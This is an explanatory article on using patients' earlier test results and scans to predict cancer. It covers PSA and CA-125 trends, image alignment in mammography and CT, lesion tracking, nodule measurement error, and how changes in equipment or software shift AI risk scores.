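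The researchers first predicted the biopsy result from age, the latest PSA, a physical examination, family history and any earlier biopsy. Adding PSA velocity raised the AUC from 0.702 to 0.709, and the improvement was even smaller for aggressive cancers. They then compared a cutoff for PSA velocity with a lower cutoff for PSA itself as ways to choose additional men for biopsy. The two cutoffs had similar specificity.

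| Type of cancer | Flagged by high velocity | Flagged by a lower PSA cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 19% | 23% |
| High-grade | 25% | 41% |
| Clinically significant | 22% | 32% |

Following the guidelines would have meant a biopsy for nearly one man in seven based on PSA velocity alone, which is how quickly PSA changes over time. A doctor who wants to find more cancers would do better to lower the PSA cutoff than to use velocity.

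Ulmert and colleagues also found no significant gain from adding PSA velocity to PSA level in a study of 4,907 screened men, 443 of whom developed prostate cancer. *Biomarkers for prostate cancer*, which reports the study, gives a correlation of 0.93 between velocity and PSA level, so the two measures carry nearly the same information. *An examination of the dynamic changes in prostate specific antigen* also found that measures of change did not improve on the current PSA in a community cohort.

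A formula from Karnes, MacKintosh and colleagues (2018), in *Prostate-Specific Antigen Trends Predict the Probability of Prostate Cancer*, helps explain the strong correlation. They assume that a healthy prostate produces a constant amount of PSA and that the extra PSA from a cancer grows exponentially. Then:

velocity = growth rate × (PSA − healthy baseline)

Suppose two men each have a healthy baseline PSA of 1 and a cancer that grows at 30% a year. If one man's PSA is 3 and the other's is 9, their PSA velocities are 0.6 and 2.4 a year. The cancers grow equally fast, but the second man's velocity is four times as high because his PSA is higher.

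Velocity is also hard to measure. Some guidelines used a threshold of 0.35 nanograms per millilitre a year. If a man's true PSA stays at 4 and each test has a typical error of 10%, two tests a year apart will show a rise above that threshold 27% of the time. More tests reduce the error, but the result still depends on how velocity is calculated. Vickers and Brewster count more than 20 methods in *PSA velocity and doubling time in diagnosis and prognosis of prostate cancer*, and many of them give quite different answers.

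Karnes and colleagues estimated how fast and how smoothly PSA rose in 310,458 American veterans who had at least two PSA tests before a biopsy. Their model had an AUC of 0.67 in men with at least four tests over three years or more, compared with 0.58 for a model based on age and a single PSA. However, the 0.58 comes from different men, who had only one test. The trend model also uses the number of tests, which can itself be a clue to the outcome. The comparison therefore does not overturn the result from Vickers and colleagues, who scored the same men with and without PSA velocity.

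Some doctors still use velocity. In the National Cancer Institute's coverage of that study, urologist Peter Carroll said velocity can "on occasion" be one factor in the decision to do a biopsy. *Optimizing Prostate Biopsy Pathways*, a January 2026 review, includes it among the measures that increasingly guide such decisions.

PSA velocity may be more useful once doctors know that a man has cancer, because the question is then whether the tumour is growing, and a trend is better suited to answering that. In *Association of Prostate-Specific Antigen Velocity With Clinical Progression*, Nelson, Javier-DesLoges and colleagues (2021) found that velocity was associated with progression in 5,296 men under active surveillance. This does not show that velocity adds information beyond the latest PSA.

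### Why the two markers differ

CA-125 rises much faster in women with ovarian cancer than in women without it. *Ovarian cancer screening* reports that in the PLCO trial it rose by an average of 19.7 U/mL a month in women with the cancer and 0.035 U/mL a month in the others. A few very steep rises could account for much of the first average, but the second shows that CA-125 is very stable in healthy women. PSA is less stable because an infection or a benign enlarged prostate can also raise it.

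The type of cancer also matters. In UKCTOCS, 82% of the cancers found by screening were of aggressive types, which can raise a marker noticeably between yearly tests. Many prostate cancers grow slowly, and biopsying men regardless of their PSA level finds some cancers too small to affect it. This doesn't fully explain why PSA velocity added little, though, because it added even less for high-grade cancers.

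ROCA's success probably doesn't depend on its particular formula. *Current and Emerging Strategies for Tubo-Ovarian Cancer Diagnostics* describes work by Blyuss and colleagues in which two other methods of interpreting a series of CA-125 results also did better than single cutoffs. One of them, parametric empirical Bayes, uses a weighted baseline like the one in the example above.

Many liver cancers release a protein called alpha-fetoprotein (AFP). Chronic hepatitis can also keep AFP high for years in a patient without cancer, and a personal baseline would help to identify such patients. But a flare of hepatitis can raise AFP temporarily, which makes a single rise harder to interpret.

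The evidence for liver cancer is also mixed. Ioannou and colleagues developed a model that predicts the disease up to three years ahead from health records. *Artificial intelligence methods applied to longitudinal data from electronic health records* (Moglia, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model did better than those using a single time point when a neural network processed the full sequence of records. Adding calculated measures of change to a simpler model did not improve it significantly. The comparison used patients' wider records, so it does not show how much the AFP trend contributes.

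### AI models that use whole records

Health records contain diagnoses, prescriptions and symptoms as well as test results. Moglia and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of AI models that use the history in these records to predict cancer, most often colorectal or pancreatic cancer. Only seven studies compared the history with data from a single time point, and their results were inconsistent. Kop and colleagues found a benefit for colorectal cancer in one study but not in a later one. Hoogendoorn and colleagues found no gain in accuracy for colorectal cancer, although their results became more stable across different types of data. In a lung cancer study by Li and colleagues, history helped when the model combined images with clinical data, but not with every type of input.

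None of the studies found that history made predictions worse, so Moglia and colleagues see weak evidence of a benefit. They also judged 90% of the studies at high risk of bias, often because too few patients had cancer or because the researchers had not checked whether the comparison patients developed cancer later.

A bowel tumour that bleeds slowly can lower haemoglobin for months before anyone notices, so it makes sense to look for trends in blood counts. Kinar and colleagues' model for colorectal cancer fits a straight line to each patient's past values, estimates the values 18 and 36 months before the prediction, and uses the difference as a measure of change. If the line gives a haemoglobin of 14.2 at the earlier date and 13.4 at the later one, the model receives −0.8. This makes patients with different test dates comparable, but it also makes a sudden fall after a long stable period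 look more gradual than it was.

The model also uses current values, so its overall accuracy does not show what the trend adds. A study by Read and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing trends with a single time point for cancers of the digestive tract. Predictions tended to be better with trends, but the study found no definite improvement.

Newer systems use language models to interpret health records. *TrajOnco* (Zeng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each patient's history into sections and gives them in order to a series of AI agents. Each agent updates a summary and adds important events to a shared memory, and a final agent scores the patient's cancer risk from 1 to 10. The agents used only data from at least a year before the diagnosis and were not trained specifically for the task. Across 15 types of cancer, each tested on 500 patients with cancer and 500 without, the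 AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.80.

For lung cancer, Zeng and colleagues also tested how the length of the records affected the system's accuracy. The AUC was 0.614 with an average of six months of records and 0.789 with 5.7 years. This large gain does not show that change over time matters, because a longer record is also more likely to mention that a patient smokes or has chronic lung disease, and those facts would be just as useful without dates. XGBoost, a conventional model trained on summaries of the records, did slightly better than TrajOnco on the same patients (AUC 0.796 compared with 0.785).

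A fairer test would compare a model given every known fact about the patient and the latest test results with the same model also given the earlier results and their dates. Without that comparison, larger datasets can't establish whether the earlier results help. Oncoformer, a transformer published in July 2026, used health records and chest X-rays from 3.67 million people in China. It reached an AUC of 0.956 for diagnosing cancer and 0.869 for predicting it up to a year ahead. These figures reflect the history, the latest results and the X-rays together, so they are weak evidence of how much the history alone helps.

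*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (November 2026) separates some of these effects, though for a different task. Its transformer used 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer to predict complications over two years. The transformer's AUC was 0.024 to 0.070 higher than that of models that did not process the results as a sequence, some of which were given calculated trends. The order and timing of results can therefore contain information that simple trends miss. But these patients had already been diagnosed, and they were tested much more often during treatment than most people are before a diagnosis.

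### Errors in a series of results

A personal baseline makes a model more sensitive to spurious changes as well as real ones. Laboratories sometimes switch to another manufacturer's test, which may give a different value for the same blood sample. In the CA-125 example, a woman whose three past results averaged 25 has an expected value of 24.3. If a new test gives values 30% higher, her result becomes about 32. That is still below the fixed cutoff of 35, but fewer than 2% of healthy women with her history would have a result that high. UKCTOCS reduced this risk by using one manufacturer's test, whereas a hospital's records may include results from several. Zhuang and colleagues warn of similar bias when diagnostic codes change or doctors record the same condition differently.

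Drugs can hide a real rise in PSA. Finasteride, which treats an enlarged prostate, roughly halves it. If a man's PSA falls from 4 to 2 on the drug and then climbs back to 4 because of a cancer, his result is the same as before he took it, and a model without his prescription record could treat him as stable. Vickers and colleagues avoided this problem because the control arm of their trial received a placebo instead of finasteride.

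A prostate infection has the opposite effect, temporarily raising PSA. To correct for this, Karnes and colleagues removed past results more than 30% above a man's fitted trend and refitted the trend. This works only once PSA has come down. If the latest result is the high one, the model cannot distinguish an infection from fast growth without another test. An unrecognised past infection can also make a later rise from cancer look like a fall.

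Irregular testing leaves gaps, and filling them can introduce false changes or hide real ones, just as it can when an earlier scan is missing. Five of the studies reviewed by Moglia and colleagues padded short histories with zeros, and three repeated the last known value. Repeating an old haemoglobin result of 14 for two years makes the patient look stable even if the level has been falling.

Language models make a related mistake with events in written records. Two reviewers checked 113 events that TrajOnco had listed for 30 patients and found 11 errors. Five were timing errors, typically because the system described something as new when it was already in the record.

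## What happens when the two scans do not line up?

A spot on a scan can change position between visits even when the tissue has not changed. A model that compares the wrong places may treat healthy tissue as a new tumour or miss a tumour that is still there. Aligning the scans reduces these errors. In a test on mammograms, the best alignment method raised the C-index by 0.04 to 0.07 compared with using the current exam alone, whereas adding an earlier exam without alignment did not help. But alignment can also hide growth by stretching the earlier image of a tumour until it matches the larger new one.

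### Why the same tissue moves

A mammography machine squeezes the breast between two plates. Harder compression spreads the tissue out, and a small change in angle shifts tissue near one plate relative to tissue near the other. As a result, two spots that appeared side by side in last year's image may overlap in this year's.

The breast also has few fixed landmarks. Krasnova, Starikova and colleagues (2025), in *MGRegBench*, asked a radiologist to mark 12 to 15 matching points, such as forks in blood vessels and specks of calcium, on each of 100 pairs of mammograms. A second radiologist then saw the points on one image of each pair and had to find them on the other. After the researchers discarded the points with the largest disagreements, the two radiologists' positions differed by an average of only 0.34% of the image's diagonal. But the first radiologist took 31.6 hours and the second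 took about 63, or almost 40 minutes a pair, which is far too slow for routine screening.

Breathing moves the lungs and the organs beneath them during CT, and patients do not always hold the same pose. *Registration is a Representation Problem* (Dey and Dalca, 2026) shows a patient who crossed their arms in one scan and held them above the head, outside the picture, in the next. Warping one scan to fit the other cannot match tissue that appears in only one of them. Alignment also does not correct differences in brightness or contrast between machines.

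### From a rough fit to a displacement map

Alignment usually starts with an affine step, which shifts, rotates, scales or slants the whole image. This corrects for a patient who lay lower on the table in one scan. A deformable step then moves different parts of the image separately, which corrects for compression or breathing. The result is a displacement map, which shows how far and in what direction each point in the earlier scan must move to reach its place in the current one.

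To find the map, the software makes this sum as small as possible:

mismatch between the current exam and the warped prior + λ × roughness of the map

The number λ sets how much weight the software gives to smoothness. If λ is 0, the software can move neighbouring points in completely different directions if that makes the images look more alike.

The Jacobian determinant is the factor by which the map enlarges or shrinks the tissue around a point. A value of 1 means no change in size, 2 means a doubling, and a negative value means the map has reversed the order of the tissue. For example, if three points lie 10, 20 and 30 mm along a line and the map moves them to 12, 25 and 21 mm, the last two have changed places, which real tissue could do only by folding over and passing through itself. The factor between those two points is (21 − 25) ÷ (30 − 20) = −0.4.

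*PET Quantification-Preserving Registration for Longitudinal Whole-Body PSMA PET/CT* (Kögl, Reithmeir and colleagues, 2026) reports how much each alignment step improved organ overlap between two whole-body scans in 20 prostate cancer cases. The overlap was 14.8% before alignment, 52.9% after the affine step and 76.5% after the deformable step. It reached 81.0% when the software used the rest of a 90-second limit to refine the map for each pair of scans.

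### What alignment adds to breast cancer prediction

Solveig Thrun and colleagues compared several ways of aligning mammograms in *The Impact of Longitudinal Mammogram Alignment on Breast Cancer Risk Assessment*, published in November 2025. They first trained an alignment network, MammoRegNet, which applies an affine correction followed by four increasingly fine deformable corrections. On the American dataset EMBED, it raised the similarity between the two images from 0.707 to 0.922, where 1 is a perfect match.

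They then built seven models to predict cancer over five years, all using Mirai's unchanged encoder, one mammographic view and at most one prior. The models differ in how they use the prior:

- Implicit alignment stacks the two exams' feature grids and passes them through two small layers, which can learn to match nearby regions but produce no map.
- Feature alignment computes a map from the feature grids while the model learns to predict cancer. A second version adds a penalty for rough maps.
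- Image alignment warps the old mammogram with MammoRegNet's map before the encoder processes it.
- The combined design encodes the old mammogram unwarped, then applies MammoRegNet's map to its features.

| Design | C-index on EMBED (95% confidence interval) | C-index on CSAW-CC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Current exam only | 0.677 (0.653–0.700) | 0.667 (0.646–0.686) |
| Unaligned prior | 0.640 (0.617–0.667) | 0.659 (0.640–0.678) |
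| Implicit alignment | 0.709 (0.686–0.733) | 0.676 (0.658–0.697) |
| Feature alignment | 0.722 (0.695–0.755) | 0.691 (0.670–0.711) |
| Feature alignment, smooth map | 0.706 (0.678–0.732) | 0.684 (0.664–0.704) |
| Image alignment | 0.723 (0.696–0.748) | 0.702 (0.681–0.721) |
| Combined design | 0.747 (0.723–0.770) | 0.704 (0.682–0.723) |

The combined design clearly beat the current exam alone on EMBED, where the intervals do not overlap. On CSAW-CC the gain was about half as large and the intervals overlap slightly, but both models scored the same images, so the gain is probably real there too. Thrun and colleagues ran significance tests only against image alignment and feature alignment. On EMBED, the combined design had a significantly higher C-index than both. On CSAW-CC, its C-index was not significantly higher than either, and it significantly beat both only in five-year AUC.

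The harm from an unaligned prior is less certain. The C-index fell by 0.037 on EMBED and by 0.008 on CSAW-CC, and the intervals overlap both times. The largest fall was in the five-year AUC on EMBED, from 0.666 (0.627–0.703) to 0.557 (0.514–0.600), which is not much better than guessing. On CSAW-CC it fell only from 0.685 to 0.668. The unaligned model also had a lower C-index than the current-exam model on both collections when the researchers removed or replaced the attention step, so the direction of the effect looks more reliable than its size.

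Thrun and colleagues conclude that a misaligned prior exam can add more noise than information. Their unaligned model is a poor test of that explanation because it averages each exam's features over the whole image before comparing them, and that average hardly changes when the breast shifts. Unlike the explicitly aligned models, it also isn't given the difference between the exams or the time between them. The rise from 0.640 to 0.747 measures the combined effect of all these changes.

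The last four designs in the table differ mainly in their displacement maps, so comparing them gives a fairer estimate of the benefit of better alignment. Their scores range from 0.706 to 0.747 on EMBED and from 0.684 to 0.704 on CSAW-CC. When the researchers rebuilt these four designs within OA-BreaCR, an earlier longitudinal model, the ranking was the same on both collections. On CSAW-CC, however, the rebuilt versions scored only 0.581 to 0.616, well below the 0.667 achieved without a prior in the main experiment, so the rest of the model can evidently matter more than the alignment.

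In the same experiments, removing the attention step lowered the C-index of the current-exam model on EMBED from 0.677 to 0.622, even though attention has nothing to compare when there is only one exam. Differences of 0.05 can therefore come from details unrelated to prior exams. The confidence intervals do not account for this variation because they come from resampling the test set, not from retraining the models. They may also be too narrow, since each woman contributes several images that are not independent.

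### Why smoother maps gave worse predictions

When Thrun and colleagues increased the penalty on rough maps for feature alignment, the maps mostly became less accurate and prediction mostly got worse. One would expect smoother maps to improve both, because real tissue cannot fold.

| Weight of the penalty | C-index, EMBED | Folded area, EMBED | C-index, CSAW-CC | Folded area, CSAW-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
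| 0 | 0.722 | 2.71% | 0.691 | 3.70% |
| 0.1 | 0.715 | 0.09% | 0.695 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.708 | 0.04% | 0.683 | 0.008% |
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.04% | 0.684 | 0.006% |
| 5 | 0.695 | 0.007% | 0.671 | 0% |

The folds themselves seem to matter little. The lightest penalty removed more than 95% of the folding, while the C-index fell by 0.007 on one collection and rose by 0.004 on the other. Most of the drop in C-index came with heavier penalties, which suppress all sharp local movement. A very smooth map moves neighbouring regions almost together, so it cannot accurately align a breast that the plates have spread unevenly.

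Another, less obvious explanation is that feature alignment learns its map while learning to predict cancer, so it can rearrange the old features in whatever way helps the prediction, even if no tissue moved that way. A smoothness penalty limits this rearrangement somewhat. Thrun and colleagues did not test either explanation, and the intervals for the heaviest penalty and no penalty overlap on both collections.

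Smoothness does not in itself harm predictions. MammoRegNet's maps gave the best predictions, with only about 0.001% of their area folded. MammoRegNet is trained only to match images, and it learns from them in much finer detail than a feature grid preserves. Its maps are also more useful to a radiologist. A map with 3% of its area folded may help a model predict cancer, but it is not reliable for finding the matching spot on an old mammogram.

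### Why other models manage without alignment

Several longitudinal models do at least as well as single-exam models without an explicit alignment step. *The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms* describes one of them and reports a modest benefit from including earlier mammograms. Many of these models condense each exam before comparing it with the others, so a shift in the breast's position makes little difference.

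Others, such as PRIME+, use attention to match regions without computing a map. The implicit design in Thrun and colleagues' study is simpler but still outperformed the current exam alone, by 0.032 on EMBED but only 0.009 on CSAW-CC. LRP-NET is a partial exception because its developers applied an affine alignment before training.

Thrun and colleagues' unaligned model also compares condensed exams, so its poor results need another explanation. Its attention step has no marker for which exam came first, whereas LongiMam's recurrent network processes the exams in order. The unaligned model was also trained partly to predict cancer from the prior exam alone. Either could have weakened the model even without misalignment.

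### Lost and swapped lesions on CT

Programs that follow individual tumours depend more directly on alignment. In *Unstable Prompts, Unreliable Segmentations* (July 2025), Rocholl, Smit and colleagues tested a common method on 300 CT scans of patients with metastatic melanoma, a skin cancer that had spread. Alignment software takes the centre of each lesion in the first scan and finds the matching point in the follow-up scan. A program cuts out a box around that point, and a model called ULS23 outlines the lesion, which should be in the middle. If ULS23 outlines several pieces, the program treats the one nearest the centre as the original lesion.

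Many of the transferred points landed close to the lesion, but a notable number missed by more than 10 mm. The method picked the wrong lesion or found none in 26.3% of cases on the first scans and 31.8% on the follow-up scans. In another 31% of follow-up cases, the lesion had disappeared and the model correctly outlined nothing. Excluding those cases, the error rate on follow-up scans was about 46%, well above the rate on the first scans.

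Misalignment does not explain all of these errors. On the first scans the box was centred on the lesion, and the method still failed in a quarter of cases. Treatment also changes the size and appearance of lesions, which makes them harder to outline. To isolate the effect of position, Rocholl and colleagues took the 30 lesions that the model had outlined best and moved the box off centre in steps of 5 mm. Correct matches fell from 100% to less than 50% at 10 mm, and to almost none beyond 25 mm. The outlines stayed good up to about 20 mm, so in many of the failures at shorter distances the method probably chose another piece that lay closer to the shifted centre.

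By that standard, some published tracking results are scored leniently. *LesionLocator* (2025) reports a success rate of about 84% on whole-body melanoma scans, but counts any match within 25 mm as a success. *LesionAgent* (Rokuss, Valanarasu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on another dataset with a limit of 10 mm. An affine alignment found 48% of the lesions, the best deformable alignment 72% and LesionLocator 56%. The paper's own system, an AI agent that checks the alignment's result and searches nearby if it looks wrong, found 89%.

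Mismatching lesions between scans can reverse the apparent result of treatment. The program records shrinkage if it confuses a lesion with a smaller neighbour, and growth if the neighbour is larger. If it finds no match, it may list one unchanged lesion as both a lesion that has disappeared and a new one. RECIST, the standard guideline for judging whether a tumour is responding to treatment, counts a new lesion as progression, so this mistake could lead doctors to stop a drug that works.

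In *Unbalanced optimal transport for robust longitudinal lesion evolution*, Qahqaie, Neumann and colleagues (2026) found this error in lung lesions from the same melanoma dataset. Matching lesions by distance alone recovered 71% of the true links between scans in 49 test patients, and its main mistake was labelling persisting lesions as new. Matching all of a patient's lesions together, using their appearance as well as distance, recovered 80%. Radiologists had outlined the lesions by hand, so missed tumours cannot explain the errors. The second method also gives less weight to regions that the alignment greatly stretched or shrank (where the Jacobian determinant is far from 1), but this made little difference, probably because the alignments were already stable.

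Errors accumulate when a program chains several steps. Rokuss and colleagues used fixed rules to connect models that find, align and outline lesions, and this chain wrongly reported progression at 33 of 56 follow-ups. Their agent used the same models but compared each apparently new lesion with the same place on the earlier scan, and it made that mistake only twice. Most of the false new lesions were old ones that the first step had missed on the earlier scan, so misalignment alone does not explain the 33 errors. The same kind of check also catches alignment errors. In one case, the alignment step pointed to a neighbouring structure without any warning, and the agent found the real lesion 30 mm away.

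### When alignment hides growth

Suppose a lung nodule has grown from 8 to 10 mm across. The alignment software can make the two scans match by enlarging the old nodule to 10 mm, and subtracting one scan from the other then shows no change. The growth is recorded in the displacement map instead. Inside the nodule, the map's Jacobian determinant, which measures local change in volume, is about (10 ÷ 8)³, or 1.95. A model that receives only the current scan and the warped earlier scan can't detect that the nodule has almost doubled in volume.

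Dong, Du and colleagues (2023) explain why this happens in *Preserving Tumor Volumes for Unsupervised Medical Image Registration*. A tumour often has no counterpart of the same size in the other image, so the software distorts it far more than the tissue around it. More flexible networks, which do better on the usual measures of alignment, can make the distortion worse. In an extreme case, reported in *Tumor aware recurrent inter-patient deformable image registration of computed tomography scans* (2024), one method erased a lung tumour completely, but it was aligning scans of two different people, which takes more warping than aligning two scans of the same person.

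In 65 pairs of scans from 50 patients with prostate cancer, Dey and Dalca found that ordinary alignment changed the measured tumour volume by about 15% on average, which for a single round tumour is about 5% in diameter. Tuning the software raised the overlap between matching organs in the two scans from 0.59 to 0.69 but did not reduce this error. Better image features reduced it to about 6%, and a penalty for any local change in volume inside a tumour reduced it to about 5%. It fell to about 3% only when the software also corrected the finished map to restore each tumour's volume. Kögl and colleagues found that organ alignment kept improving during training after the preservation of tumour volume had peaked. Developers who choose the version that aligns organs best may therefore choose one that distorts tumours more.

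The penalty and the correction protect only the tumours that the software has marked. Dey and Dalca deliberately marked too much tissue as possible tumour, to avoid missing any. Dong and colleagues instead run the alignment once, treat regions with an unusually large change in volume as likely tumours, and preserve the volume of those regions in a second alignment. In screening, a small early cancer that neither method marks would not be protected.

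It is unknown how much real tumour change is hidden when an old mammogram is warped to match a new one. MammoRegNet's high similarity and rare folds do not rule out this problem, because stretching an old tumour to fit a new one increases similarity and requires no fold. The accurate predictions suggest that enough of the real change remains to be useful, but Thrun and colleagues did not measure tumour size before and after warping.

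A safer approach is to use alignment only to find the right place, then measure the lesion on each original scan. Rokuss and colleagues' agent works this way. An alignment error can still lead it to the wrong lesion, but cannot distort the measured size of the right one.

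## Which changes between visits are mistaken for cancer, and which cancers look unchanged?

Two perfectly aligned scans can still differ for reasons other than cancer. Measurement error alone can make a small lung nodule seem to grow by 15% between scans taken minutes apart, and a software upgrade on a mammography machine can triple the share of women whom an AI model would recall. Cancers also commonly look unchanged between scans. Of 76 lung cancers found by screening, only 7% had measurably grown after three months. With a stricter definition of growth, fewer harmless changes are mistaken for cancer, but more cancers are classified as unchanged.

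### Measurement error

To measure a nodule's volume, software first outlines the nodule on the CT scan. The outline varies from scan to scan because the patient takes a deeper or shallower breath, the heartbeat moves the lung, or the software draws the border differently where the nodule touches a blood vessel.

*Defining growth in small pulmonary nodules using volumetry* (Bartlett, Kemp and colleagues, 2021) measured this error in 100 small nodules. Each patient was scanned, got off the table, and was scanned again 2 to 13 minutes later, so no nodule had time to grow. About 95% of the differences in measured volume fell between −16.4% and +14.6%, and the most extreme were −24% and +33%. The scanner, settings and radiologist were the same both times, so errors in ordinary follow-up are probably larger.

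A measured change contains the errors of both measurements. If each has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the two errors are independent, their variances add up:

error of the difference = √(σ² + σ²) = √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ

Prokop, Schaefer-Prokop and colleagues (2025), in *Aggressiveness-guided nodule management for lung cancer screening in Europe*, explain the growth limits recommended by the European Society of Thoracic Imaging (ESTI). They assume that 95% of repeated volume measurements differ by less than 15%, which means that a single measurement is accurate to within about 11%. For diameters measured by hand, the corresponding figures are 1.5 mm and 1.1 mm. The margin for the difference between two measurements is less than twice the margin for one because the two errors sometimes partly cancel.

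Errors that change both measured volumes by the same percentage cancel out when growth is calculated. For example, a program that overestimates every volume by 10% still gives the right percentage growth, unless the hospital replaces it between visits.

### Half a millimetre of growth

Suppose a round nodule measures 6.0 mm on one scan and 6.5 mm on the next. Volume depends on the cube of the diameter, so the nodule has gained (6.5 ÷ 6.0)³ − 1, or 27%. If the scans were 90 days apart, the doubling time is:

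90 × ln 2 ÷ ln(1.27) = about 260 days

If the scans were a year apart, the doubling time is about 1,050 days. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* (McCusker, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) reports that among growing nodules of roughly this size in the NELSON trial, 9.9% of those with a doubling time of up to 400 days were cancer, compared with 0.8% of those above 600 days. Half a millimetre of growth over 90 days therefore suggests about twelve times the cancer risk of the same growth over a year, although even the faster growth is usually harmless.

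Guidelines also differ on whether this nodule counts as growing. The table applies the ESTI limits and those of the Australian screening programme, which McCusker and colleagues helped to design.

| Rule for growth | 90 days apart (doubling time 260 days) | 6 months apart (530 days) | 1 year apart (1,050 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESTI: doubling time under 250 days at 3 months, 400 at 6 months or 500 at 12 months | No | No | No |
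| Australia: volume up by more than 25% and doubling time under 600 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both, if measured by hand: diameter up by more than 1.5 mm | No | No | No |

ESTI sets lower limits for shorter gaps because the nodule has had less time to grow, while the measurement error stays the same. With a margin of 15 percentage points, the true gain in the example is between 12% and 42%. Over 90 days, that gives a doubling time of 180 to 540 days, so the nodule has probably grown, but its growth rate is very uncertain. Older software had a margin of up to 25 points, which would give a doubling time anywhere from 150 to almost 3,000 days.

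If a radiologist measured the nodule by hand, half a millimetre is well within the measurement error. *The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians*, written for doctors in Australia and New Zealand, gives error margins of up to 2 mm in diameter and 27% in volume, so the entire gain in volume could also be error.

Bartlett and colleagues suggest that a 15% increase may already be real growth in small nodules and could justify closer monitoring. McCusker and colleagues kept the limit at 25% because a national programme, unlike Bartlett's study, uses many scanners, software packages and readers. The higher limit seems sensible for that setting. Even under the ideal conditions of Bartlett's study, about 25 of every 1,000 unchanged nodules would appear to have grown by more than 15%.

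Measurement errors can also affect the data used to train AI. *Lung nodule malignancy classification with associated pulmonary fibrosis* describes a model whose developers used a doubling time of 500 days as the threshold for malignancy, based on volumes their own software had estimated. By that rule, the nodule in the example would be labeled malignant after 90 days and benign after a year. A model trained on such labels can learn to treat measurement error as a sign of cancer.

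### A new machine or new software

Hahn, May and colleagues (2025) warn in *Anforderungen an die Qualitätssicherung von KI-Modellen für die Lungenkrebs-Früherkennung*, a German position paper on quality assurance for AI, that a change in scan settings between visits can mask real changes in a lung nodule's volume. Switching to a different measurement program adds further variation. *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT*, the ESTI recommendation, describes the software and the nodule's shape as more important sources of error than the scanning technique. Software differences are also easier to fix, because a hospital can't repeat the old scan on the new machine but can measure it again with the new program, as Prokop and colleagues advise.

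The best evidence on how equipment affects AI scores comes from mammography. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), Blum, Morant and colleagues ran a commercial model on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. The model looks at one exam at a time and gives it a score of up to 100. The researchers adjusted the average scores for age, breast density and other differences between the women.

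| Machine | Adjusted average score | Median score of cancers found at screening | Women flagged at a score of 23 or more | Cancers found at screening but not flagged by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 16.6 | 75 | 23.5% | 2 of 62 |
| GE | 15.8 | 74 | 22.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 6.4 | 28 | 5.0% | 12 of 33 |

The developer had trained the model mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the low scores on Philips images. Blum and colleagues compared different women on different machines, so other differences between the screening sites may contribute to the gap, though they are unlikely to explain all of it.

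A model can rank women almost equally well on two machines and still give systematically different scores. In *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, the AUC was 0.93 on one manufacturer's machines and 0.92 on another's, but at the same threshold, sensitivity was 90.1% on the first and 81.8% on the second. A hospital can correct for this by setting a separate threshold for each machine, but comparing an old score from one machine with a new score from the other would still be misleading.

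A newer machine from the same manufacturer can also shift the scores. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's model, which also uses only the current exam, would have recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. When the researchers tried the model at two London screening services in 2023 and 2024, with thresholds based on older data, it would initially have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. New machines were one likely reason, but the women screened and the readers' habits had also changed.

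A software upgrade on an existing machine can have an even larger effect. In Grampian, Scotland, a commercial single-exam model would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before such an upgrade and 24% to 39% afterwards. The model had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate stayed about the same. Four machines received the upgrade on different dates, and the model's recall rate jumped each time, which makes other explanations unlikely.

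Updating the AI also changes the scores, even for identical images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial product, on 117,709 Norwegian screening exams. Of the 737 cancers found at screening, 7.9% received the highest score only from the newer version and 1.5% only from the older one. The older version could not compare exams, according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*. A clinic that follows scores over time can avoid this problem by running the new version on the old images too.

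### How equipment changes affect a longitudinal model

The studies of Swiss, Scottish and Google screening data all tested single-exam models, so they provide only indirect evidence about longitudinal models. The simplest way to compare results over time is to track a single-exam model's score. If a clinic doing this replaced a Philips machine with a Siemens one, Blum's figures suggest that the average woman's score would rise by about 10 points with no change in her breasts. Switching from Siemens to Philips could hide a real rise.

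A model that compares images or features could make the same mistake, because the new machine changes the whole image. But if both exams come from the same machine, its effects may largely cancel out. A longitudinal model could then be less sensitive to equipment than a single-exam model, except at the first visit after the machine changes, when the error could affect every patient with an earlier exam.

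Separate thresholds are also harder to set for a longitudinal model. Blum and colleagues used a separate threshold for each of three machines, which reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%. With one prior scan, there are nine combinations of old and new machine, and some may be too rare to provide enough cancers for a reliable threshold.

Injected contrast dye can also make an unchanged lesion look brighter or larger on one scan than on another. The dye reaches tissues and washes out over minutes, so the lesion's appearance depends on how long after the injection the scan starts. A model can account for this only if it is given the timing or has learned to recognise it from the surrounding tissue.

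### Changes in the body and after treatment

Normal changes in the body can look suspicious on a mammogram. When a woman loses weight, her breasts lose fat and the remaining tissue can look denser. Hormone therapy after menopause can also increase density. These changes usually affect both breasts, while a new cancer usually appears in one place. Comparing the two breasts, as LongiMam does, can therefore help distinguish them.

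In the lung, infection and inflammation can produce a new nodule within weeks. Prokop and colleagues calculated how fast a nodule must have grown if it was too small to see on the previous scan. They assumed a modern scanner can detect a nodule of 4 cubic millimetres, about 2 mm across. A nodule just below that size would have to double in volume every 13 days to reach 500 cubic millimetres, or almost 10 mm across, within three months. The fastest-growing cancer in a Korean study they cite took 31 days to double.

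Very fast growth therefore makes infection more likely than cancer. A longitudinal model has to learn that cancer risk first rises with the speed of growth and then falls. A rule that always treats faster growth as more dangerous would give many infections the highest risk scores.

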